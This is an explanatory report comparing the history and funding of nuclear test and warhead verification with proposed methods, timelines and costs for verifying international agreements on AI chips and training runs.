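Britain did its most realistic work with the United States. In 2010 and 2011 the two countries rehearsed the monitored dismantling of a warhead at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its nuclear weapons. They used an accurate mock-up with real nuclear material and simulated explosives. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a Los Alamos review, describes how easily events could disrupt the participants' confidence in the process.

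In 2015 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In 2017 they held a two-week exercise called Letterpress at Honington, a former nuclear bomber base in England, using the cases of retired British bombs. The inspectors practised checking the withdrawal of warheads from service, which could plausibly happen much sooner than their supervised destruction. A senior Swedish participant said privately that they had never learned as much in any other two weeks.

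The partners never published a detailed report on the exercise. They had planned to draft a model verification protocol, but by 2018 they promised only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects Britain and the United States felt more comfortable with the vaguer wording. The partnership ended in 2019.

The United States also started a much broader group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which first met in March 2015. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* lists three working groups, each led by two countries, including one on technical problems led by Sweden and the United States. The partnership divided dismantlement into 14 steps and at first studied only a single warhead, so that members could avoid arguing about a whole treaty. Its second phase covered entire stockpiles, which are a harder subject.

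In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly also began setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, which should start work in 2027. A similar group worked on test-ban monitoring for twenty years, but it could share seismograms freely, whereas most members of the new group will not be allowed to examine the warheads they have to discuss.

### Why both sides must trust the same device

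The main difficulty is getting the host and the inspector to trust the same plutonium detector. The inspector fears that a detector supplied by the host might contain a hidden program that turns on the green light whenever the host wants, while the host fears that one supplied by the inspector might contain a spare memory chip that stores the whole gamma-ray recording.

Each side can examine the device, but the last to do so also has the last chance to alter it. Checking the device is harder after a measurement because it may then contain secret data. The host will not want the inspector to take it home and dismantle it, even though that would be the best way to find out whether it had worked as agreed.

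The Trilateral Initiative faced this difficulty. If the IAEA had supplied the equipment, Russia or the United States would have examined it by methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have had to check that nobody had tampered with it. A host that rejected the equipment might not have explained why or returned it. The parties concluded that they would have to design, build and test the devices together, and keep checking them together afterwards. The initiative ended before they could do so.

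Britain and Norway tried to make their device simple enough for both sides to check. They wrote two versions of its software that did the same calculations, to find out which one an outsider could check more easily. One was in a high-level programming language, which is easier to read but relies on a compiler, a program that translates it for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but very close to the instructions the machine runs.

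Working together also creates a risk that inspectors who get on well with their hosts will mistake trust in the hosts' intentions for confidence in their own ability to detect cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish between the two. In an adversarial inspection, friendly relations would be poor evidence that the box worked.

### Comparing objects without measuring them

A group at Princeton looked for a way to avoid recording secret data at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser and colleagues explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets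 in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but he cannot tell what it was.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of X-ray picture. That picture would be highly secret, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the picture's negative. If the object matches the reference warhead, the picture and negative add up to the same total at every detector, so the inspector sees a blank image.

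Here is an example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000 counts, the number that would arrive with no object in the way:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (secret) | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| Preload (secret) | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Total with a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fake with a part missing (secret) | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Total with the fake | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

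Real counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the total, or about 32 here. An excess of 150 is nearly five times that and almost certainly means the objects differ, but an excess of 50 could easily be chance. With a beam ten times as strong, the difference that produced an excess of 50 would produce one of 500, against a typical variation of 100, so the inspector could detect it.

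The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the preloads were exact numbers, the total would vary by about 17 counts at the first detector and 24 at the second, and over many tests the inspector could use that difference to work out the hidden picture. The host therefore creates the preloads with neutrons too, so that they also vary and a genuine warhead produces the same variation at every detector.

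A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare one set of detectors for each object, including the reference warhead, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which object. With one fake and one genuine warhead, the host has a 50 percent chance of avoiding detection in each round. The chance of avoiding detection in all five of five rounds is one in 32, about 3 percent. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds.

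With more objects, cheating gets harder. If the host mixes one fake and its matching preload in with n objects, the chance of escaping detection in one round is

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

where β is the chance that a mismatched pair passes by luck. For ten objects and a β of 0.1, P is 0.19. Two independent rounds would reduce it to about 4 percent.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a working version built in the laboratory. It used seven detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with, and the team counted the bubbles in photographs. The inspector could keep some of the detectors and test them independently.

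The team arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal cover to stand in for a warhead. A matching arrangement gave totals that varied at random around 1,191 bubbles, as expected. The team then tested four fakes. The system clearly detected a mirror image, an arrangement with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence was weaker against the fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time.

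The experiment showed that the principle works, but under easy conditions. The team used one neutron energy and viewed the objects from one direction, and the objects contained no nuclear material. Secrecy is guaranteed only if the host follows the rules. A fake or a mismatched preload produces a pattern that may reveal something about the object. Philippe and colleagues see this risk as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest mistake could also reveal information.

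Other researchers have tried a different kind of physical encryption. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, so a neutron beam can reveal what an object is made of. Simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* suggested that measuring a warhead's nuclear core could take less than a second with an existing type of neutron source. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with the method. The host puts a filter in the beam without disclosing its composition, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. The inspector can still infer an upper limit on the object's mass, but a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful.

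Specialists at Sandia and Los Alamos reviewed the Princeton method at a one-day exercise in September 2014. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) identifies a basic weakness. The method proves that objects match each other, so a set of empty containers would all match. The inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly genuine, and somebody has to guard it from then on. The Princeton group suggested taking this warhead from a deployed missile, which would help but would not prove that it was genuine.

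The reviewers thought more highly of the inspector's last-minute choice. It gives the inspector an active role while the host keeps control of the equipment, and it could work with other kinds of detector. They also noted that a successful test leaves nothing secret in the detectors, so the inspector could take them away and check them. That would remove one of the worst problems with information barriers, though the reviewers said poor alignment between the object and the detectors could leak information.

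### Who paid for the research

Warhead inspection research has been cheap compared with the test-ban network. Most of it took place inside weapons laboratories, whose budgets rarely list it separately. Published figures are easier to find for Britain and American universities.

Britain spent £2.2 million on arms control verification research in the 2010–11 budget year and £2.1 million the year after. Plant estimates the budget at £2–3 million a year, compared with more than £40 billion over a decade for the nuclear weapons programme. He calls this less than 0.01 percent of weapons spending, but his figures work out at about 0.06 percent. As of 2019, Britain had funded academic verification research only through subcontracts from its weapons establishment.

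The United States has given universities much more independence. It funded two groups of universities in succession, the Consortium for Verification Technology and the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification. Each was to receive around $5 million a year for five years, or about $50 million for both. Each year's grant was larger than Britain's research budget in this field. The money also trains students who may later work at the national laboratories, and an inspection system would need such people whichever device it used.

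The Princeton project, which pursued an unusual idea, began with both private and public support. Global Zero, a campaign for nuclear disarmament, gave a grant, Microsoft's research arm contributed staff time and other help, and the Energy Department's plasma physics laboratory at Princeton provided money. The government was the only likely customer for the work, and by 2014 NNSA had committed $3.5 million over five years.

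Nicholas describes several newer American programmes, including an NNSA initiative to prepare for future arms control. The State Department was also working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, to develop and test monitoring equipment with other countries.

### Was the research wasted?

Almost sixty years after Field Test 34, no treaty has used any of these systems to check a warhead. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the governments never wanted them. Russia and the United States abandoned the Trilateral Initiative when the legal text was almost ready. The 1991 withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships had also gone ahead without any inspection device.

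Research can also be a substitute for disarmament. Plant argues that Britain talked readily about inspecting the destruction of warheads, which was a distant prospect, but became less comfortable when exercises began to resemble a real commitment. He asks whether the work served disarmament or only disarmament diplomacy. British governments also had a domestic reason to fund verification research, which gave ministers something to offer the many Labour members of parliament who opposed nuclear weapons.

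Mayhew draws the opposite lesson from the Trilateral Initiative, which is that governments don't develop inspection technology when they have no plans for a treaty. When they do want one, the technology isn't ready, and their interest may fade before it is. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) calls for similar preparation in AI, where inspectors would also have to check hardware without learning its owners' secrets.

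The dates partly support Mayhew. The scientists first demonstrated the AVNG thirteen years after the initiative began, while political support lasted about five years. With more money and attention, they could surely have worked faster. But a finished device would not have saved the project in 2002, when neither government wanted to continue. The device needed to be ready in the late 1990s, so the work should have started during the Cold War.

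The case for early research is strongest for slow work that money cannot speed up very much. Security officials need years to approve foreign equipment near warheads, and inspectors and hosts need practice with each other's rules. The case is weaker for finished devices, because Norway and the United Kingdom found that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be impossible to use under a real one. It therefore seems sensible to spend a few million dollars a year on people, exercises and prototypes, but not to place a large order for inspection machines.

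Negotiators may also choose not to measure warheads at first. Mayhew and colleagues describe proposals to track declared warheads with tags, seals and cameras as they move between bases, stores and workshops. Inspectors would not check what was inside the containers, but a cheating government would have to keep an extensive false account consistent with everything other countries already knew about its arsenal. This approach would be easier for nuclear powers to accept and could begin sooner than a system based on the AVNG, which the IAEA would still have to authenticate for itself.

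## AI inspection methods and who pays for them now

Some specialists would begin warhead verification by tracking declared objects before measuring what is inside them. An AI agreement could likewise start by tracking AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a deal led by the United States and China that would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the chips and how their owners use them.

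Three long reports cover most of the proposed methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to introduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into six layers, any of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford) covers which agreements states could verify today and which would need years of preparation. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and Baker reports, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reports.

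Baker and colleagues divide AI inspection into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work is what its owner says it is, that the declared models pass any required tests, that known data centres are running no undeclared work, and that no large group of chips is hidden elsewhere.

### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method is to visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could start immediately, a register of owners and locations would take less than a year, and joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data centre's gates would take up to two years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes a precedent for joint monitoring, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen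 years and watched every truck that left.

It may also be possible to locate a chip remotely. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ c × τ / 2

where d is the distance from the server to the chip, c the speed of light and τ the time for the round trip. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, to show that no other machine sent it. But a state that extracted the key could send false replies from the approved location, and it is unclear whether current chips could prevent this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take two to four years.

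Undeclared chips are a much harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. It looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely find more.

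Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a state could break an agreement on large-scale computing at a site too small for satellites to identify.

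New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If governments monitored those factories, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Reading power and network traffic

At a declared data centre, inspectors could measure how much power the chips use. During training, thousands of chips typically calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use is less regular when the chips run a model that answers users' questions, because demand varies.

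Inspectors can then do what the three reports call compute accounting:

U = N × T − ΣD

where U is the unexplained chip-hours, N the number of chips, T the hours in the period and ΣD the total chip-hours of declared work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the measurements are accurate only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide 360,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. That may be tolerable at first, but it becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

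An operator could also disguise forbidden training as permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites electrical recordings from NVIDIA H200 chips that include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. Researchers can use such recordings to test their methods against this kind of cheating, but the work is still at the research stage. Scher and Thiergart estimate that suitable sensors would take one to three years to develop. Precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip, so manufacturers would have to produce millions. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

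Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines, would show more. Some of the most informative traffic runs between neighbouring chips, over proprietary links that manufacturers would have to redesign before anyone could tap them. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the activity, and they are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

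*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a data centre's traffic without revealing its contents. The device would compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, for everything that enters or leaves. If inspectors later asked what the chips had been doing, the operator would have to produce records that give the same hashes. The gateway is still only a schematic design.

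A cruder option is to limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. A link that carries one megabyte a second can transmit more than 100,000 words of text a second. But training a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups might require exchanging updates of about 200 gigabytes, each of which would take more than two days to send. Developers can compress updates, and they keep getting better at training across distant sites, so the limit would need regular revision. The great advantage of this approach is that inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

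### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could check what a training run involved by repeating parts of it. The developer would log the code, data and settings, and regularly save a copy of the unfinished model. Inspectors would choose a segment at random, rerun the logged steps from the saved copy at its start, and see whether they lead to the next copy.

If a fraction f of the segments are false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

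P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the segments in a log are false, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the same figure as for the containers in the Trilateral Initiative. In a log of 100,000 segments, inspectors would repeat only 0.3 percent of the computation.

The same calculation can give slightly different results each time it is run, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheat might exploit. Researchers have also found that a developer might be able to fake a log of training that never took place. A developer could also split a large training run into several that look small. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose that every run start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that no run can secretly continue an earlier one.

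The log contains a company's most valuable secrets, so this work needs a cluster of computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting side supply and secure the chips, while the host controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, much like an information barrier the size of a building. If the inspectors don't trust the host's model of chip, they can ask the host to adapt its code to run on the inspectors' chips. One expert interviewed by Baker's team said that simulating the host's chip instead would be about 10,000 times slower.

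Parts of this method have reached the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, hopes to see more of this work, and its article reports no results from the pilot. A trusted data centre is further off. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that someone build a fully verifiable one.

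### Chips and boxes that reveal tampering

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner while a program runs and then signs the result. Together, these features could produce certificates showing which code and data went into a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used confidential computing to run private safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

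These features probably would not stop a government. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Epoch later counted five times as many advanced chips.

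One method is to put existing chips or servers in boxes that show whether anyone has opened them, and have inspectors examine a random sample. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing and disables it if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips that reveal tampering would take one to five years and FlexHEG two to five, though they think engineers could design and test one version in under two.

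Governments may be reluctant to install a device that can switch off their chips, because a rival might use it for sabotage. Even a simple sensor could conceal a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and letting hosts take apart a random sample of the devices. These precautions are sensible, but they would make every installation slower and more expensive.

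### Interviews and inspections

Data centre staff may know things that sensors miss. Inspectors could interview them, and an agreement could protect and reward those who report violations. These methods need little new technology, but they work badly if only a few loyal people know about the cheating. Baker and colleagues also considered better lie detectors but decided not to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

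*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" for ordinary visits, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The paper also cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet feasible.

Staffing would be a problem too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Not every inspector would need to be a senior engineer, since counting chips takes less expertise than judging a training log.

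### How long the methods would take

The time estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart and cover both design and introduction:

| Method | Stage in 2026 | Estimated time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Could begin now | Under 1 year | A way to find undeclared chips |
| On-site inspection | Deployable | Could begin at once | Access and trained staff |
| Remote location checks | Development | 2–4 years | Keys that a state cannot extract |
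| Power and other sensors | Research | 1–3 years | Mass production, and tests against cheating |
| Network taps | Prototype | 1–3 years, as sensors | Access to links between chips |
| Re-running logged work | Prototype | 1–5 years | Protection against false logs |
| Trusted data centre | Proposal | 1–6 years | A design both sides accept |
| Tamper-evident chips | Development | 1–5 years | Proof against a determined state |
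| Interviews and whistleblowing | Could begin now | Under 1 year | Evidence of how well they work |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They assumed political support like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and treated the work of thousands of people as easy to arrange. With ordinary budgets and negotiations, the methods would probably take much longer.

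Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about equipment outside the chip, which they think engineers could design, build and deploy in as little as several months. But they admit that nobody knows how difficult, slow or expensive it would be to record all network traffic on a large scale. Several months seems plausible for a simple device in a few data centres, but hard to believe for millions of devices that rival governments must first examine.

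Harack and colleagues think confidential computing on existing chips could allow a rapid start, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could defeat it. They differ partly because Harack and colleagues' plan adds constant physical monitoring of the hardware. Both groups think new security features in future chips would be a slow option, since those chips would take years to make up a large share of the world's supply.

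Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as separate layers. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on these human sources alone. The Oxford report also assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. If that is right, checks have to cover far more sites than Baker's plan does, since it exempts small-scale computing.

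Their overall conclusions are closer. Harack and colleagues say states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues set no date but expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. None of the three gives a total cost for a verification system in its main findings.

### What commercial demand already pays for

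Cloud customers want to use rented computers without letting the computers' owner read their data. That gives chip makers a reason to develop confidential computing, and NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of it. Data-centre operators buy cameras, power meters and network equipment for their own purposes. An AI inspection system could use all of these, much as the test-ban network uses commercial computers.

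Commercial security has limits, however, because buyers want speed, and extra protection can slow a chip down or delay its release. Even companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000 for a serious hardware vulnerability. A state trying to hide a forbidden training run could spend far more than that to find one.

A bank that rents chips distrusts the cloud company but trusts the chip's manufacturer. Under a treaty, the suspect state has the chips in its own buildings, and American and Chinese inspectors may not trust manufacturers from each other's countries. Each side would want to examine the design, watch the manufacturing and take finished devices apart.

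No ordinary customer needs a data centre that two rival governments run together, or a record proving that an operator left nothing out, so these parts of the system have a single-buyer market. A company can use a signed certificate to show that it ran a safety test, but a treaty inspector also wants to know about jobs that have no certificate.

Export controls already create some government demand for AI inspection. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and wants to know where exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends methods such as live video tours of data centres, in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The study argues that such checks would be useful now and could also serve as a trial for a future treaty. The trial would be incomplete because a seller can pressure customers to accept inspection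 by refusing to supply them otherwise. That pressure would not work on a treaty partner that makes its own chips.

### Who funds the work

Public figures for AI verification are scarce, and the larger sums are for neighbouring subjects:

| Payer | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA and the US National Science Foundation | June 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million per award | University research on AI for national security |
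| ARIA, a British research agency | May 2026 | £59 million for the whole programme | AI tools that help prove critical systems secure |
| UK AI Security Institute | By 2025 | Not stated | Pilot of confidential safety tests |
| A government that Amodo does not name | 2026 | Not stated | Team that attacks a verification testbed |

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the American programme. DARPA, which ran Vela under an earlier name, justified the programme by citing national security problems that companies neglect because solving them has no immediate commercial use. This argument fits treaty verification well, but the programme covers a much wider field. The reported size of the awards comes from Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, not from the agencies.

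The British programme is even further from arms control. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team defending computer systems, and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking them. In this programme, "verifying" a system means proving mathematically that it behaves as intended. Some of the techniques might help inspectors trust the software in a monitoring device, but the programme does not pay for checks on a foreign data centre.

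The testbed in the last row is closer to what a treaty would need. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs it on racks of H100 servers. The government-funded team decides how to test the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. That independence matters because a company selling verification devices has little reason to disclose their weaknesses. Amodo gives no budget figure for this project or for its own pilot.

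Totals for philanthropic grants and AI companies' own spending on verification are hard to find. Baker and colleagues name philanthropists, AI security institutes and DARPA as possible funders. The Institute for Progress wants philanthropists to pay for prizes, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start programmes on AI verification. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year, which would cover the office's other work too. These were recommendations in August 2026.

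### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives. By August, more than 1,300 people had signed.

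The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. This wording probably made the letter easier to sign, but it gives engineers little idea of what to build. A device that counts chips could not show how much of a company's research its AI models were doing.

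Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China.

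Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. They can answer many questions inside a willing company, but they don't need equipment that a rival state would trust. Most of Amodei's proposals would therefore increase demand for domestic auditors more than for equipment to verify treaties.

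Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. If he is right, the missing treaty equipment matters much more than Amodei's essay suggests. But diplomacy had made little progress. Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in September the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss pacing but did not expect a treaty to result.

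This uncertainty is one reason to hesitate over early funding. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because countries are still working out how they want to use AI for national security. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence through openness. They also point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while there is no accepted way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. The lack of such a measure is a bigger problem for agreements about what models can do than for limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips and measure their power use.

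Equipment could also become outdated. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change enough every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would need to keep revising the rules for AI. A five-year project to build a sensor for today's chips might finish after the chips' owners had replaced them. Research on how to detect false logs or examine a rival's hardware should stay useful longer than any one device.

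Koopmanschap and Barten raise a different concern, about where the money would go. They compared eight proposed agreements and found that most of the measures deal with chips already being monitored, while fewer deal with finding hidden ones. Better sensors in declared data centres would not help find hidden chips. The Institute for Progress, which favours early funding, says that a decision to slow AI could delay new medicines and other benefits, and warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

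Amodo, which is building prototypes, says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one claim. Britain and Norway had a similar problem with their warhead verification equipment.

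## What the costs and timelines imply for AI inspection

Nobody can price an AI inspection system precisely until governments decide which claims it should check. The nuclear programmes do give a sense of scale, because they show what governments paid for similar work and how long it took. The table below converts their budgets to 2026 dollars with the US consumer price index (CPI-U):

2026 dollars = original sum × 330 / index in the original year

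The index averaged 29.9 in 1961, 160.5 in 1997 and about 322 in 2025. The 2026 figure of 330 is an estimate because the average for that year isn't final. A dollar in 1961 is equivalent to about $11 in 2026.

| Case | Start | First prototype | First routine use | Highest known yearly spending | Known total | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American seismic research | 1959 | Early 1960s | 1965 (Montana array) | $730 million (1961) | $3.5 billion, to 1987 | Continues |
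| Detection satellites | 1959 | 1961–62 | 1963 | $400 million (2025, with some ground research) | Unknown | In use |
| International trials | 1976 | 1984 | 1995 (continuous trial) | $62 million (data centre only) | $320 million (data centre only) | Ended in 2000 |
| Test-ban network | 1996 | Inherited from the trials | 2000 (first certifications) | $162 million (2025) | $4.8 billion | 293 of 321 stations certified |
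| Xenon detectors | Mid-1990s | 1999 | By 2008 | Unknown | Unknown | 26 of 40 systems certified |
| Warhead inspection | 1963 | 2009 (joint devices) | Never | $7 million (US university grants) | $60 million (US university grants) | Research |

Some of the totals depend on assumptions about when the money was spent: that the seismic money from before 1970 was spread evenly over the 1960s, that the test-ban budgets were equal from 1997 to 2025, and that the university grants in the warhead total ran from 2014 to 2024.

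All the known totals are too low. The National Research Council left the operating costs of the Air Force's monitoring centre out of its yearly figures for seismic research, and much of that spending is classified. The satellite figures omit the cost of rockets and spacecraft, and there is no separate budget for the early years. The totals also exclude host governments' spending on their own stations, most of the weapons laboratories' warhead work, and the design costs of the four xenon systems.

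The decline in American seismic research funding is also steeper after adjusting for inflation. In 2026 dollars, ARPA's seismic research budget fell from $264 million in 1970 to $36 million in 1979, a cut of 86 percent. It rose again in the early 1980s but peaked at about $62 million, less than a quarter of the 1970 level.

### Physics, permission and customers

Vela's satellite work and seismic research began in the same year under the same agency. The Defense Department started the programme in September 1959, and the first satellites reached orbit about four years later, in October 1963. The first stations of an international network were certified 41 years after the seismic research began.

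Physics explains part of the difference. X-rays cross empty space unchanged, while seismic waves pass through rock that scientists in 1959 knew little about. But by one account, by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had demanded in 1963, so the physics took them about ten years. Roughly another 27 years passed before the test-ban treaty opened for signature, and the CTBTO then took four more years to certify its first stations. Researchers made useful progress during the wait, including the 1985 small-array design that other countries copied. Still, for most of those 41 years the main obstacle was that governments were unwilling to stop testing or to admit foreign instruments.

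The work went quickly once a government gave permission. The Natural Resources Defense Council had a station running in Kazakhstan within about two months of signing its agreement with Soviet scientists, and the Black Sea experiment took little more than a year to arrange. A satellite needs no permission from the country it observes, which is probably the main reason the Vela satellites were ready so soon.

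Having an existing customer helped in other ways. The Air Force wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty, so it kept paying for satellites and seismology when diplomacy stalled. The CTBTO gave the designers of xenon detectors a clear sensitivity requirement, and within about three years of the treaty's signing, four detectors were running in a side-by-side comparison. But the CTBTO couldn't afford to buy detectors quickly, and 26 years after the comparison began, it had certified only 26 of the 40 systems.

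No treaty created demand for warhead inspection technology, and its developers had little access to real warheads. The Black Sea experiment showed that plutonium was fairly easy to detect, but harder to detect without revealing the warhead's design. Lack of money may have slowed progress too, since the American university grants were about a hundredth of Vela Uniform's peak budget. No government has tried a warhead inspection programme on Vela's scale, so it is hard to know what one would have achieved.

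AI inspection combines these situations. Governments can use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's consent, and intelligence agencies already want the results. Counting chips in declared buildings requires permission but little new technology. Re-running a rival's training from its logs would require access to secrets that companies and governments guard closely, so the history of warhead verification is the best guide to how long that might take.

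### An illustrative budget

The estimates below are for an agreement among the United States, China and a few other countries with large data centres. They are in 2026 dollars and show how the assumptions affect the cost.

The research estimate starts from the number of people available. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. For the methods that rely on chips, network taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues list eleven tasks, including checking a finished chip against its design and predicting how much power a given job should use. The low estimate is for 100 people, double the Institute's figure and about nine for each task, and the high estimate is for 500.

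Each person costs $400,000 a year in the low case and $1 million in the high case, including overheads. The precedent for the low figure is the industry rate that Sandia used in 2015 to price the CTBTO's software, which comes to about $380,000 a year today. The precedent for the high figure is the prototype data centre in Virginia, which cost about $1.2 million a year per staff member, though that also covered its other expenses.

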